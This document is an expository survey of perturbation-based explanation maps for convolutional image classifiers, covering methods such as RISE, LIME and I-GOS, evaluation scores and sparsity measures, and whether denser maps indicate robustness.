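# Perturbation-based explanation maps across convolutional networks and what they say about robustness

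## Convolutional networks, explanation maps and kinds of robustness

An explanation map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is an image-shaped array of numbers that scores how much each pixel or region matters to an image classifier's output. Perturbation-based methods compute these scores by altering parts of the image and measuring how the output changes. The resulting maps can show what a classifier relies on. For example, in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) could shift one network away from the label "ping-pong ball" only by deleting pixels of the players and the bat as well as the ball.

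The same method gives visibly different maps on different networks. Some maps mark a thin scatter of pixels, while others fill much of the object. A map's density is the share of the image it marks as important. Wagner and colleagues suggested in passing that the denser maps of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 could mean that these networks are more robust. Whether a dense map indicates a robust network depends partly on how the network's architecture shapes the map, and partly on what "robust" means, because researchers use the word for several properties.

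### How a convolutional network works

A convolutional network turns an image into a list of class scores by passing it through a sequence of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of learned weights, the kernel, slides across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, a feature map. A layer usually has many kernels, and each produces its own feature map, or channel. The network then applies a nonlinear function to the feature maps, typically one that sets negative values to zero.

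Two settings control the size of the output. The stride is the distance between successive stops of the kernel, and padding is a border of zeros around the input. For an input of side $i$, a kernel of side $k$, stride $s$ and padding $p$, Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the output side as

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

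A 3×3 kernel with stride 2 and padding 1 turns a 5×5 input into a 3×3 output. A 6×6 input also gives a 3×3 output, because the kernel never reaches the last row and column of the padded grid. For the 6×6 input, the kernel therefore covers padding zeros only at the top and left edges.

Convolutional networks use padding because convolutions otherwise remove pixels from the image's borders. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ten layers of 5×5 kernels, which reduce a 240×240 image to 200×200, a loss of 30% of its area. Padding preserves the borders, but the kernels there combine real pixels with zeros that aren't part of the image.

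Pooling layers also slide a window over the input, but they have no weights. They output the largest value in the window (max pooling) or the average (average pooling). A 2×2 window with stride 2 halves the grid's height and width.

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its side as

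$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel side minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. Three 3×3 layers at stride 1 therefore give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels, while the same three layers after a total stride of 16 add 96. This calculation, extended to networks with several paths, gives the last feature map a receptive field of 195 pixels in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50, compared with a usual input width of 224 pixels.

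Those figures overstate how much of the image has a substantial influence on the output. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each input pixel's influence by the derivative of an output unit with respect to that pixel, and proved that in many cases it falls off from the centre like a bell curve. Central pixels have more influence because more paths connect them to the output unit. In one dimension, with kernels two pixels wide and every weight equal to one, the influence of pixel $t$ after $n$ layers is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$, so four layers give 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. The width of the bell curve grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to $n$. Luo and colleagues also found that downsampling enlarges the effective field and skip connections reduce it.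 ResNet-50's theoretical field of 483 pixels is therefore poor evidence that the network draws evenly on the whole image.

A skip connection carries a layer's input $x$ around the next few layers and adds it to their output $F(x)$, giving $y = F(x) + x$. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced this design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* because plain networks got worse as they got deeper. On ImageNet, the large photo collection used in most of the comparisons, their plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.5%, against 27.9% for the 18-layer one. Adding skip connections lowered the 34-layer error to 25.0%.

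Normalisation layers keep the values inside a network in a steady range. During training, batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. After training, it uses stored averages, so the rescaling is fixed. Layer normalisation always computes the mean and standard deviation from the individual image, so hiding part of the image can change the rescaling.

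At the end, the softmax function converts the class scores $z$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Scores of 5, 3 and 0 become 88%, 12% and under 1%. The network's confidence is the percentage for the highest-scoring class. It can drop because evidence for that class disappears or because evidence for another class grows.

### Six architectures

The six networks below use different methods to shrink the image by a factor of 32 on each side, so a 224×224 input ends as a grid of roughly 7×7.

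| Network | Steps that shrink the image | Skip connections | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 11×11 convolution at stride 4, three max-pooling layers | none | local response |
| VGG-16 (2014) | five 2×2 max-pooling layers | none | none |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 7×7 convolution at stride 2, four max-pooling layers | none | local response in the original |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 7×7 convolution at stride 2, one max-pooling layer, three stages that open at stride 2 | added | batch |
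| DenseNet (2016) | 7×7 convolution at stride 2, one max-pooling layer, three average-pooling layers | concatenated | batch |
| ConvNeXt (2022) | 4×4 convolution at stride 4, three 2×2 convolutions at stride 2 | added | layer |

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. It has only five convolutional layers, and the coarse first layer reduces the image's height and width to about a quarter of their original size. AlexNet uses local response normalisation, an older scheme that scales each value down according to the activity in neighbouring channels.

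Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, tried local response normalisation on an 11-layer network, saw no gain and dropped it from the deeper ones. Their VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers, all with 3×3 kernels at stride 1. Each pads its input with a one-pixel border of zeros, so only the pooling layers shrink the feature maps.

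GoogLeNet is a stack of nine Inception modules. *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning* (2016) describes each module as running 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and a max-pooling step in parallel, then concatenating the results. Simonyan and Zisserman note that GoogLeNet reduces resolution more aggressively in its early layers than VGG does.

Where ResNet-50 shrinks the grid, the skip connection passes through a 1×1 kernel at stride 2, which uses one position in four and ignores the other three. The main path originally had its stride in a 1×1 layer too. Later implementations, including the one in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), moved it to the 3×3 layer, so two networks called ResNet-50 can differ in which main-path layer has the stride.

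DenseNet extends skip connections so that, within a block, every layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers, stacked instead of summed. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design choices from vision transformers, a newer family of image models that cut the picture into patches. Its first layer also cuts the picture into patches, using 4×4 windows that don't overlap.

The overlap between windows determines how many of them cover each position. In VGG-16's pooling and all of ConvNeXt's shrinking steps, the windows tile the grid, so every position falls into exactly one. Windows of 3×3 at stride 2 overlap, so they cover some positions once, others twice and others four times.

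### Perturbations and gradients

The main alternative to perturbation is the gradient map, built from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels. These derivatives describe the effect of a very small change, whereas a perturbation method makes a large change by hiding a region and then runs the network again.

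The two can disagree badly. Suppose a network assigns 99.9% confidence to "school bus". The derivative of that confidence with respect to the bus score is $p(1-p)$, about 0.001, so a gradient taken at the confidence is close to zero everywhere. Cover the bus, and the confidence may collapse. (Taking the gradient of the score before the softmax avoids this particular trap.)

Wagner and colleagues point out that perturbation cannot remove information from an image without putting something in its place, such as grey, blur or noise. The measured change in the network's output therefore reflects both the lost information and whatever replaced it.

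### Three ways for a model to be robust

Adversarial robustness means keeping the right prediction under small changes chosen to cause an error. Under the usual definition, a network is robust on an image $x$ if it classifies $x + \delta$ correctly for every change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. A common limit on ImageNet is 4/255, or four steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

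A linear classifier shows why such tiny changes can have a large effect. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of these values, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts each value by one brightness step (1/255) in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 5.9. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 0.015.

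Corruption robustness is a network's ability to keep making the right prediction under noise, blur, weather effects or compression. Benchmarks usually report it as an average over many corruption types and severities. These corruptions are closer to random changes and are not chosen to fool the network, so a model can handle them well and still fail under attack.

Robustness to removal means keeping the right prediction when parts of the image are hidden. The network receives $m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot r$, where $x$ is the original image, $m$ is a mask with ones where the image is kept and zeros where it is hidden, and $r$ is the reference image that fills the gaps. Robustness depends heavily on whether the mask is placed at random or where it causes the most errors. A network that identifies a bird by its head alone will still be right under most random masks that hide a tenth of the picture,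 but will fail when the mask covers the head.

Robustness to removal concerns large changes to a small part of the image, whereas adversarial robustness concerns small changes that can cover all of it. Hiding a 32×32 square changes 2% of the pixels, each by up to the full brightness range. An adversarial change within 4/255 can alter every pixel, but none by more than 1.6% of that range. A network can tolerate one kind of change without tolerating the other. Perturbation maps are made by hiding parts of an image, so they are directly linked to robustness to removal, but any link to the other two kinds of robustness has to be shown with evidence.

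### Adversarial training

The standard way to raise adversarial robustness is to train on attacked images. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$, a measure of error, over labelled images $(x, y)$. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within the permitted change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right].$$

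The training program alternates between the two parts. For each image in a batch, it starts from a small random $\delta$, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changes $\delta$ by a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then clips $\delta$ to the limit $\varepsilon$ and repeats the process a few times. After that, it updates the weights using the altered images with their original labels. With ten such steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting network is usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images.

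The inner search finds a harmful $\delta$, but seldom provably the worst one, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. It also trains the network only against changes that the constraint allows. These are faint changes spread over the whole image, so measurements are needed to tell whether the network also becomes more robust to a missing patch.

### A robust model and a stable explanation

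Other papers use "robustness" for a property of the explanation map. An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly but the prediction does not change. A model is robust if its prediction stays the same under slight changes to the image. Papers often call both properties "robustness", although either can occur without the other.

The linear classifier's gradient map is its list of weights, which is the same for every image, so the explanation is stable. Yet the attack above moves the score by 5.9, enough to flip any label with a smaller margin. The opposite happens when a score varies with some pixel value $x$ as $5 + 0.001\sin(1000x)$. The score stays within 0.001 of 5, so the label is safe, but its slope swings between −1 and 1, so the gradient map changes completely with tiny changes in $x$.

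The suggestion about ResNet-50 and VGG-16 concerns whether these models keep the same predicted labels under changes that make other networks fail. A result about stable explanations is relevant to this only if the experiment also tracked the predictions.

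## How perturbation methods produce a map

The simplest perturbation method covers one part of an image at a time and runs the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. Let $x$ be the image, $x_{[u]}$ the same image with a grey square centred on pixel $u$, and $f_c$ the network's output for class $c$. The map shows the drop in output at each position:

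$$S(u) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{[u]}).$$

In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, one late feature map responded most strongly to text on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel. A map of the output can therefore differ from a map of the network's internal activity.

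The method needs access only to the network's output. The user chooses the square's colour, step and size, and the size strongly affects how dense the map looks. A feature 10 pixels wide overlaps a 10-pixel square at 19 positions along each axis, and a 90-pixel square at 99. In a 224×224 image, the same feature can therefore mark 0.7% of the map with the smaller square and almost 20% with the larger one. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and recommends 35×35 as a trade-off between sharpness and smoothness.

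Hierarchical perturbation (HiPe), described in *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021), starts with large squares and uses smaller ones only in the areas that matter most to the output. On a 224×224 image, the first pass covers 49 overlapping squares of 56×56 pixels, one at a time, each with its own average colour, and adds any drop in the output to the map. HiPe then drops the areas that score below the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest values, splits the rest into smaller squares and repeats. On ResNet-50 this took under a second per image. But like the sliding square, HiPe hides only one place at a time, so it can miss evidence when either of two objects is enough to support the prediction. In a kitchen photograph, covering the oven or the microwave alone may barely change the output, while covering both changes it a lot.

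### Averaging random masks

Random masks hide many places at once, so they can pick up such combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones with equal probability, enlarge it smoothly to 256×256 and cut out a 224×224 window at a random offset. They multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and record the output. After $N$ masks $m_1, \dots, m_N$, the value of pixel $u$ is an average of the masks weighted by the outputs:

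$$S(u) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m(u)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(m_i \cdot x)\, m_i(u).$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, ignoring the masks' soft edges, a pixel's value in a RISE map is the network's average output over all masks that leave the pixel visible. Suppose an image has two regions, and the output is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the left one, 0.1 with only the right one and 0 with neither. The left region gets (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the right one gets (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The right region contributes little, but its value is far from zero because the left region is also visible in half of the masks that show the right one. A RISE map therefore has no natural zero, and measuring its density requires choosing a cut-off first.

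RISE also needs only the network's output, but it has to run the network thousands of times. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so the VGG-16 maps would be about 1.4 times as noisy, all else being equal. They acknowledge that some of their maps contain background noise, and a low cut-off would include that noise in the measured density.

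### Fitting a linear model to superpixels

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides random combinations of pieces that follow the image's content. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros records which superpixels stay visible, and the program greys out the others to make a perturbed image $z$. It runs the network on many such images and fits a weight to each superpixel:

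$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f_c(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to perturbed images that are close to the original, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The program allows at most $K$ superpixels to have non-zero weights. Superpixels with positive weights support the class, and those with negative weights count against it.

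The map has one value per superpixel, and $K$ limits how many of these values can be nonzero. With 50 equal superpixels and $K = 10$, the map can cover at most 20% of the image, whatever the network. Because the fit is linear, it can only approximate a network that relies on two superpixels occurring together. Explaining one prediction of an Inception network took Ribeiro and colleagues around ten minutes.

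### Optimising a mask

The alternative to averaging over many masks is to search for one that is especially informative. The search works on the perturbed image

$$e = m \cdot x + (1 - m) \cdot r,$$

with mask values $m$ from 0 to 1 and the reference image $r$. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set out two objectives. The preservation objective looks for a small region that is enough to keep the class score high:

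$$\min_m \; \lambda \|m\|_1 - f_c(e).$$

The deletion objective looks for a small region whose removal brings the score down:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \|1 - m\|_1 + f_c(e).$$

Here $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, so it measures how much of the image remains. The results are a preservation set and a deletion set, and their sizes can differ a lot. If a photograph shows two similar dogs, keeping one may preserve the label "dog", but removing the label requires hiding both.

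The sparsity weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of area kept. The preservation objective favors keeping a region only if doing so raises the score by more than $\lambda$ times the region's size. For the same network and image, a higher $\lambda$ therefore gives a sparser map.

Gradient descent solves both problems. The program computes how the objective changes with each mask value, shifts the values slightly in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats. This requires gradients through the network, so access to the network's output alone is not enough.

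It also creates a risk that the earlier methods largely avoid. The optimiser can lower the score by drawing a pattern that confuses the network in a place with no evidence for the class. Such a false explanation is adversarial evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. They use three countermeasures. The mask has only 28×28 values, which the program enlarges by a factor of eight and blurs. The image shifts by a few pixels at random during the search, so that the mask can't depend on exact positions. And the objective gains a smoothness term, total variation:

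$$\lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta .$$

With their setting of $\beta = 3$, a jump from 0 to 1 along a row adds $1^3 = 1$ to the penalty, while ten steps of 0.1 add only $10 \times 0.1^3 = 0.01$. The term therefore penalises fine patterns more than soft blobs. It also rules out thin marks that might be genuine evidence. Wagner and colleagues' method, FGVis, keeps a mask value for every pixel and instead filters the gradients to block adversarial evidence.

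Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps per image on GoogLeNet, usually with a blurred copy of the image as the reference. They also considered a constant colour and random noise, but found that sharp contrasts make adversarial evidence easier to create.

### Looking further ahead than the gradient

Gradient descent follows only the slope at the current mask, so the search can be slow or stop at a poor solution. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, replace the slope of the score with an average of slopes along a path to the reference image:

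$$\frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial}{\partial m}\, f_c\!\left( \tfrac{s}{S}\, m \cdot x + \left(1 - \tfrac{s}{S}\, m\right) \cdot r \right).$$

With $S = 20$, the program runs the network on twenty images that range from almost pure reference to the current perturbed image. The class score is low at the reference, so the averaged slope points towards a large drop even if the score is nearly flat around the current mask. The sparsity and smoothness terms use their ordinary gradients. For each update, the program tries a large step and shortens it until the objective falls enough.

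This method, I-GOS, optimises the deletion objective and needed at most 15 steps, compared with up to 500 when Qi and colleagues ran Meaningful Perturbation. At full resolution on ResNet-50, it took 6 seconds per image, compared with 17 for Meaningful Perturbation and 62 for RISE. The user can choose any mask size from 7×7 to 224×224. Finer masks capture thin objects such as the legs of a daddy longlegs, but they require adding random noise to the images as extra protection against adversarial evidence. Qi and colleagues could not prove that the search converges, and they found that I-GOS usually works badly when the network is wrong or has less than 1% confidence in the class.

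The follow-up, *iGOS++* (2020), optimises one mask for deletion and another for preservation, and multiplies them to get the map. Its smoothness term allows the mask to change abruptly where the image has an edge. The number of settings to choose has grown, and *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) lists two for RISE and twelve for iGOS++.

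An image can also contain several sufficient regions, which a single mask does not show. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the group behind I-GOS, reports that a significant number of images do. The group went on to search for sets of patches, and *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) later applied this approach across architectures.

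### Fixing the area

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove the price on area and set the area itself. For a chosen share $a$ of an image with $|\Omega|$ pixels, they look for the mask that gives the highest score:

$$m_a = \underset{m:\ \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|}{\arg\max}\; f_c(m \otimes x).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for a variable blur: the lower a pixel's mask value, the more strongly the program blurs that pixel.

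To enforce the target area, the program sorts the mask's values and compares them with a list that has the right number of ones. For a mask of five pixels with a target area of 40%, the ideal sorted list is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. If the mask's sorted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the squared differences add up to 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. The program multiplies this penalty by a very large weight and subtracts it from the score, so the mask ends up close to the target area, with values close to 0 or 1. The weight does not need careful tuning, because it only serves to enforce the constraint.

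Fong and colleagues build a smooth mask by giving each pixel the largest value among its neighbours, after reducing each neighbour's value according to its distance. A lone peak of 1 stays at 1 and gains a soft edge, whereas an ordinary blur would flatten it to a much lower value.

They repeat the search at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, then report the smallest area that reaches a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the score for the full image:

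$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(m_a \otimes x) \ge \tau f_c(x)\}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, the masked image has to score at least as high as the original. A small part of the image can meet this requirement. In a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards $a^*$, so in most cases $a^*$ marks a real threshold and not a chance peak.

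Fong and colleagues say that their design removes all tunable settings from the optimisation. Cooper and colleagues disagree, listing the learning rate, the number of iterations, the mask's enlargement factor and the degree of blur among the choices that remain. The design does remove the trade-off between score and area, but changing the blur can still change the mask. The search is also slow, taking about 53 seconds per image in Cooper and colleagues' tests.

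| Method | Access to the network | Detail of the map | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | output | about the width of the square | size, step and colour of the square |
| HiPe | output | finer where the output drops most | replacement for hidden pixels |
| RISE | output | smooth, from 7×7 grids | number of masks, grid size, share of cells kept |
| LIME | output | one value per superpixel | superpixel method, $K$, number of samples, $\sigma$ |
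| Meaningful Perturbation | gradients | 28×28, enlarged | $\lambda$, smoothness weight, reference, steps |
| I-GOS, iGOS++ | gradients | chosen by the user, up to 224×224 for I-GOS | $\lambda$, smoothness weight, reference, mask size |
| Extremal Perturbations | gradients | smooth region with little ranking inside it | areas, width of the soft edge, blur, steps |

### Insertion and deletion scores

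Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores to judge whether a map identifies the pixels that matter. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels in order of their value on the map, highest first, and runs the network after each step. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed. A low score is good, because removing the right pixels makes the confidence drop sharply early on. For the insertion score, the program starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a high score is good.

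Suppose the confidence is 0.9 on the full image and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 after the program has removed 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels. The area is the average height of each segment times its width:

$$0.25 \times (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.025) = 0.225.$$

A worse map might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, for an area of 0.51. If restoring pixels raises the confidence from 0 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the insertion score is 0.69.

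The deletion and insertion scores need to be read together, because adversarial evidence can produce a good deletion score without a good insertion score. When Qi and colleagues removed the smoothness term from I-GOS, its deletion score on VGG-19 at full resolution improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, but its insertion score fell from 0.52 to 0.37. Altering the pixels selected by the new masks could disrupt the prediction, but showing only those pixels did much less to restore the class.

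The deletion and insertion scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. If a map runs from 0 to 1, squaring every value leaves fewer pixels above a cut-off of 0.5 but doesn't change the ranking or the scores. A good score therefore doesn't show that a map has the right density, and the scores offer little guidance on choosing $\lambda$. When Qi and colleagues raised both the sparsity and the smoothness weight a hundredfold on VGG-19 at 28×28, the deletion score moved only from 0.083 to 0.090 and the insertion score from 0.54 to 0.57.

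Mask size affects the scores more. On ResNet-50, going from a 224×224 mask to a 7×7 one raised I-GOS's deletion score from 0.04 to 0.16 and its insertion score from 0.58 to 0.66, because each step removes or restores a larger piece with more context. The scores also depend on the network's confidence. RISE had an insertion score of 0.73 on ResNet-50 and 0.67 on VGG-16, which Petsiuk and colleagues attribute to ResNet-50 being the better classifier. A gap in scores between two networks is therefore weak evidence about their maps, and showing a network images with missing pixels adds further biases.

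### Comparing maps from two networks

Fong and colleagues object to the sparsity weight because it trades off quantities with no common unit. The class score, the mask's area and its smoothness all go into one sum, and different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. This is a serious problem when comparing two networks, because the same $\lambda$ can have a different effect in each.

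In a simple example, an image has four equal regions. Network A scores the correct class 0 when every region is hidden, and that score rises as the regions are revealed in order of importance. One rival class always scores 3. Network B is a copy of A that multiplies all final scores by three, so it gives every image the same label as A. The two networks are therefore equally robust in every sense that concerns predictions.

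| Regions shown | A: score | A: confidence | B: score | B: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 73% | 12 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 95% | 18 | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 98% | 21 | 100% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 99% | 22.2 | 100% |

When the preservation objective uses scores, with a penalty of $\lambda = 1.5$ per region, A's map covers two regions because the third would add only 1. B's map covers three because the third adds 3 and the fourth would add only 1.2. B's map is denser, though the networks differ only in scale. If the objective uses confidence instead, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the order reverses, and A's map covers two regions while B's covers one, because B's confidence is already close to 1 after the first region.

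Fixing the mask's area avoids this. Tripling a score doesn't change which mask maximises it, so at 50% of the image both networks get the same two regions. Searching for the smallest sufficient area also gives both networks the same result, as long as the threshold is a fraction of each network's own score before the softmax. At 90% of the full-image score, both need three regions. If the threshold were 90% of the full-image confidence instead, A would need two regions and B would need one. However, the score before the softmax does not reflect changes in the rival classes' scores.

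Fixing the area in advance also fixes the map's density. Two maps at 10% can differ in where the marked regions lie and in the score they reach, but not in how much of the image they cover. Density can vary between networks only through $a^*$, which is a coarse measure because Fong and colleagues tested only six areas. Networks that require 21% and 39% of the image would both get an $a^*$ of 40%.

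Singh and Namboodiri point out in *Saliency As A Schedule* that a fixed area also has to suit the size of the objects in the dataset. Their method ranks all pixels and optimises twenty masks from that ranking together. The mask areas are spread evenly up to the full image, and each larger mask contains the smaller ones. This gives a curve of score against area for each network, so a researcher can compare two networks across the whole range instead of at one fixed area.

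## What the density of a map measures

The density of a map depends on the measure used, and two measures can rank the same two maps in opposite order. The same density can be evidence for or against robustness, depending on whether the map shows a preservation set or a deletion set.

### Measures of a map's values

Let $c_1, \dots, c_N$ be the non-negative values of a map. The simplest measure of density is the share of values above a threshold. The preservation objective penalises the L1 norm, $\|c\|_1 = \sum_i c_i$.

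The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the values sorted from smallest to largest as $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\|c\|_1} \cdot \frac{N-k+\frac12}{N}.$$

It equals 0 when all values are the same and approaches 1 when a single value in a large map accounts for the whole sum, so a higher index means a sparser map. Hoyer sparsity also runs from 0 to 1 in this direction, but it compares the sum of the values with the root of their summed squares, $\|c\|_2$:

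$$H = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \|c\|_1/\|c\|_2}{\sqrt{N}-1}.$$

Entropy treats each value as a share of the total, $p_i = c_i/\|c\|_1$, and measures how evenly the total is spread:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A map's entropy ranges from 0 bits, when only one value is non-zero, to $\log_2 N$ bits, when all $N$ values are equal, so higher entropy means a denser map.

Two example maps, A and B, each have a 4×4 grid of patches. In map A, eight patches have a value of 0.6 and eight have a value of 0. In map B, one patch has a value of 1 and the other fifteen have a value of 0.1.

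| Measure | Map A | Map B | Denser map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 0.5 | 50% | 6% | A |
| Share above 0.05 | 50% | 100% | B |
| L1 norm | 4.8 | 2.5 | A |
| Gini index | 0.50 | 0.34 | B |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.39 | 0.56 | A |
| Entropy | 3.00 bits | 3.32 bits | B |

Map B has a sharp peak on a faint, even background. Hoyer sparsity squares the values, so the peak dominates and B looks sparse. The Gini index gives the most weight to the smallest values, so the background makes B look dense. By the thresholded share, B looks sparse if the threshold lies above the background and dense if it lies below.

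Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, judged fifteen measures by six criteria. Sparsity should fall when part of a large value moves to a smaller one, and when every value rises by the same amount. It should rise when one value becomes very large, and when zeros are added to the list. It should stay the same when every value doubles, and when a second copy of the list is added to the first. Only the Gini index met all six criteria. Hoyer sparsity failed only the one about copies, while the L1 norm and the thresholded count met one each. Neither of their two forms of Shannon entropy met any. With its sign reversed, the entropy defined above meets four criteria and fails those about copies and zeros.

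Some of these criteria matter a lot for explanation maps. Copying each value of map B into a 2×2 block gives an 8×8 map of the same picture. The Gini index stays at 0.34, but Hoyer sparsity falls from 0.56 to 0.48, so Hoyer sparsity is a poor choice for comparing maps of different resolutions.

The criterion about zeros makes the Gini index sensitive to object size. A smaller object on a plain background gives a sparser map even if the network treats it the same way. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, encountered this with handwritten digits, where most pixels are black and even an ordinary network can have a high Gini index. They therefore compared two networks on the same images and reported the difference.

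Ignoring the overall scale is an advantage for gradient maps. If a network's scores triple, its gradients and their L1 norm triple too, but the Gini index and Hoyer sparsity don't change. An absolute measure suits masks better, because their scale has a meaning. A mask of 1 everywhere keeps the whole image, and a mask of 0.1 everywhere keeps very little of it, yet both have a Gini index of 0.

Using several measures guards against a result that depends on only one of them. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) reported the L1 norm of the gradients, the share of values below several thresholds, and Hoyer sparsity. All three shifted toward sparser maps after adversarial training.

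The explanation method can affect the measured density more than the network does. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) computed a Gini-style index on 1,000 images for ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based networks. Across all eight, RISE scored between 0.02 and 0.04, the sliding square between 0.37 and 0.51, and LIME between 0.76 and 0.90. The order of the networks also changed with the method, and ResNet-50 had the sparsest maps with the sliding square but the densest with LIME. Nishankar and colleagues warn that the index mixes concentration with resolution, so a method that uses large superpixels can score as sparser just because its maps are coarse. A comparison of networks therefore has to use one method at one resolution, and even then the ranking may not hold for another method.

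### The size of a preservation set

Counting the pixels a network needs to classify an image avoids the question of how to summarise a map's values. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) reports these counts for fifteen image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. Its program, ReX, splits an image into four parts and runs the network on copies that hide different combinations of them. It splits the parts that preserve the label into smaller ones and repeats the test. After twenty rounds, each starting from a different random split, it ranks the pixels by how much they contributed to keeping the label. It then adds pixels to a blank image in that order until the network gives the original label.

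On average, the sets covered 5–8% of the image for three ConvNeXt models, 13–14% for three versions of ResNet-152 and 23–25% for three Inception models. Kelly and colleagues interpret a small set as a sign that the network performs well on masked images, although they add that very small sets may indicate overfitting. If they are right, *sparse* maps go with robustness to removal, the reverse of what Wagner and colleagues suggested. The models also differ in size, training data and accuracy, so the figures do not isolate the effect of architecture.

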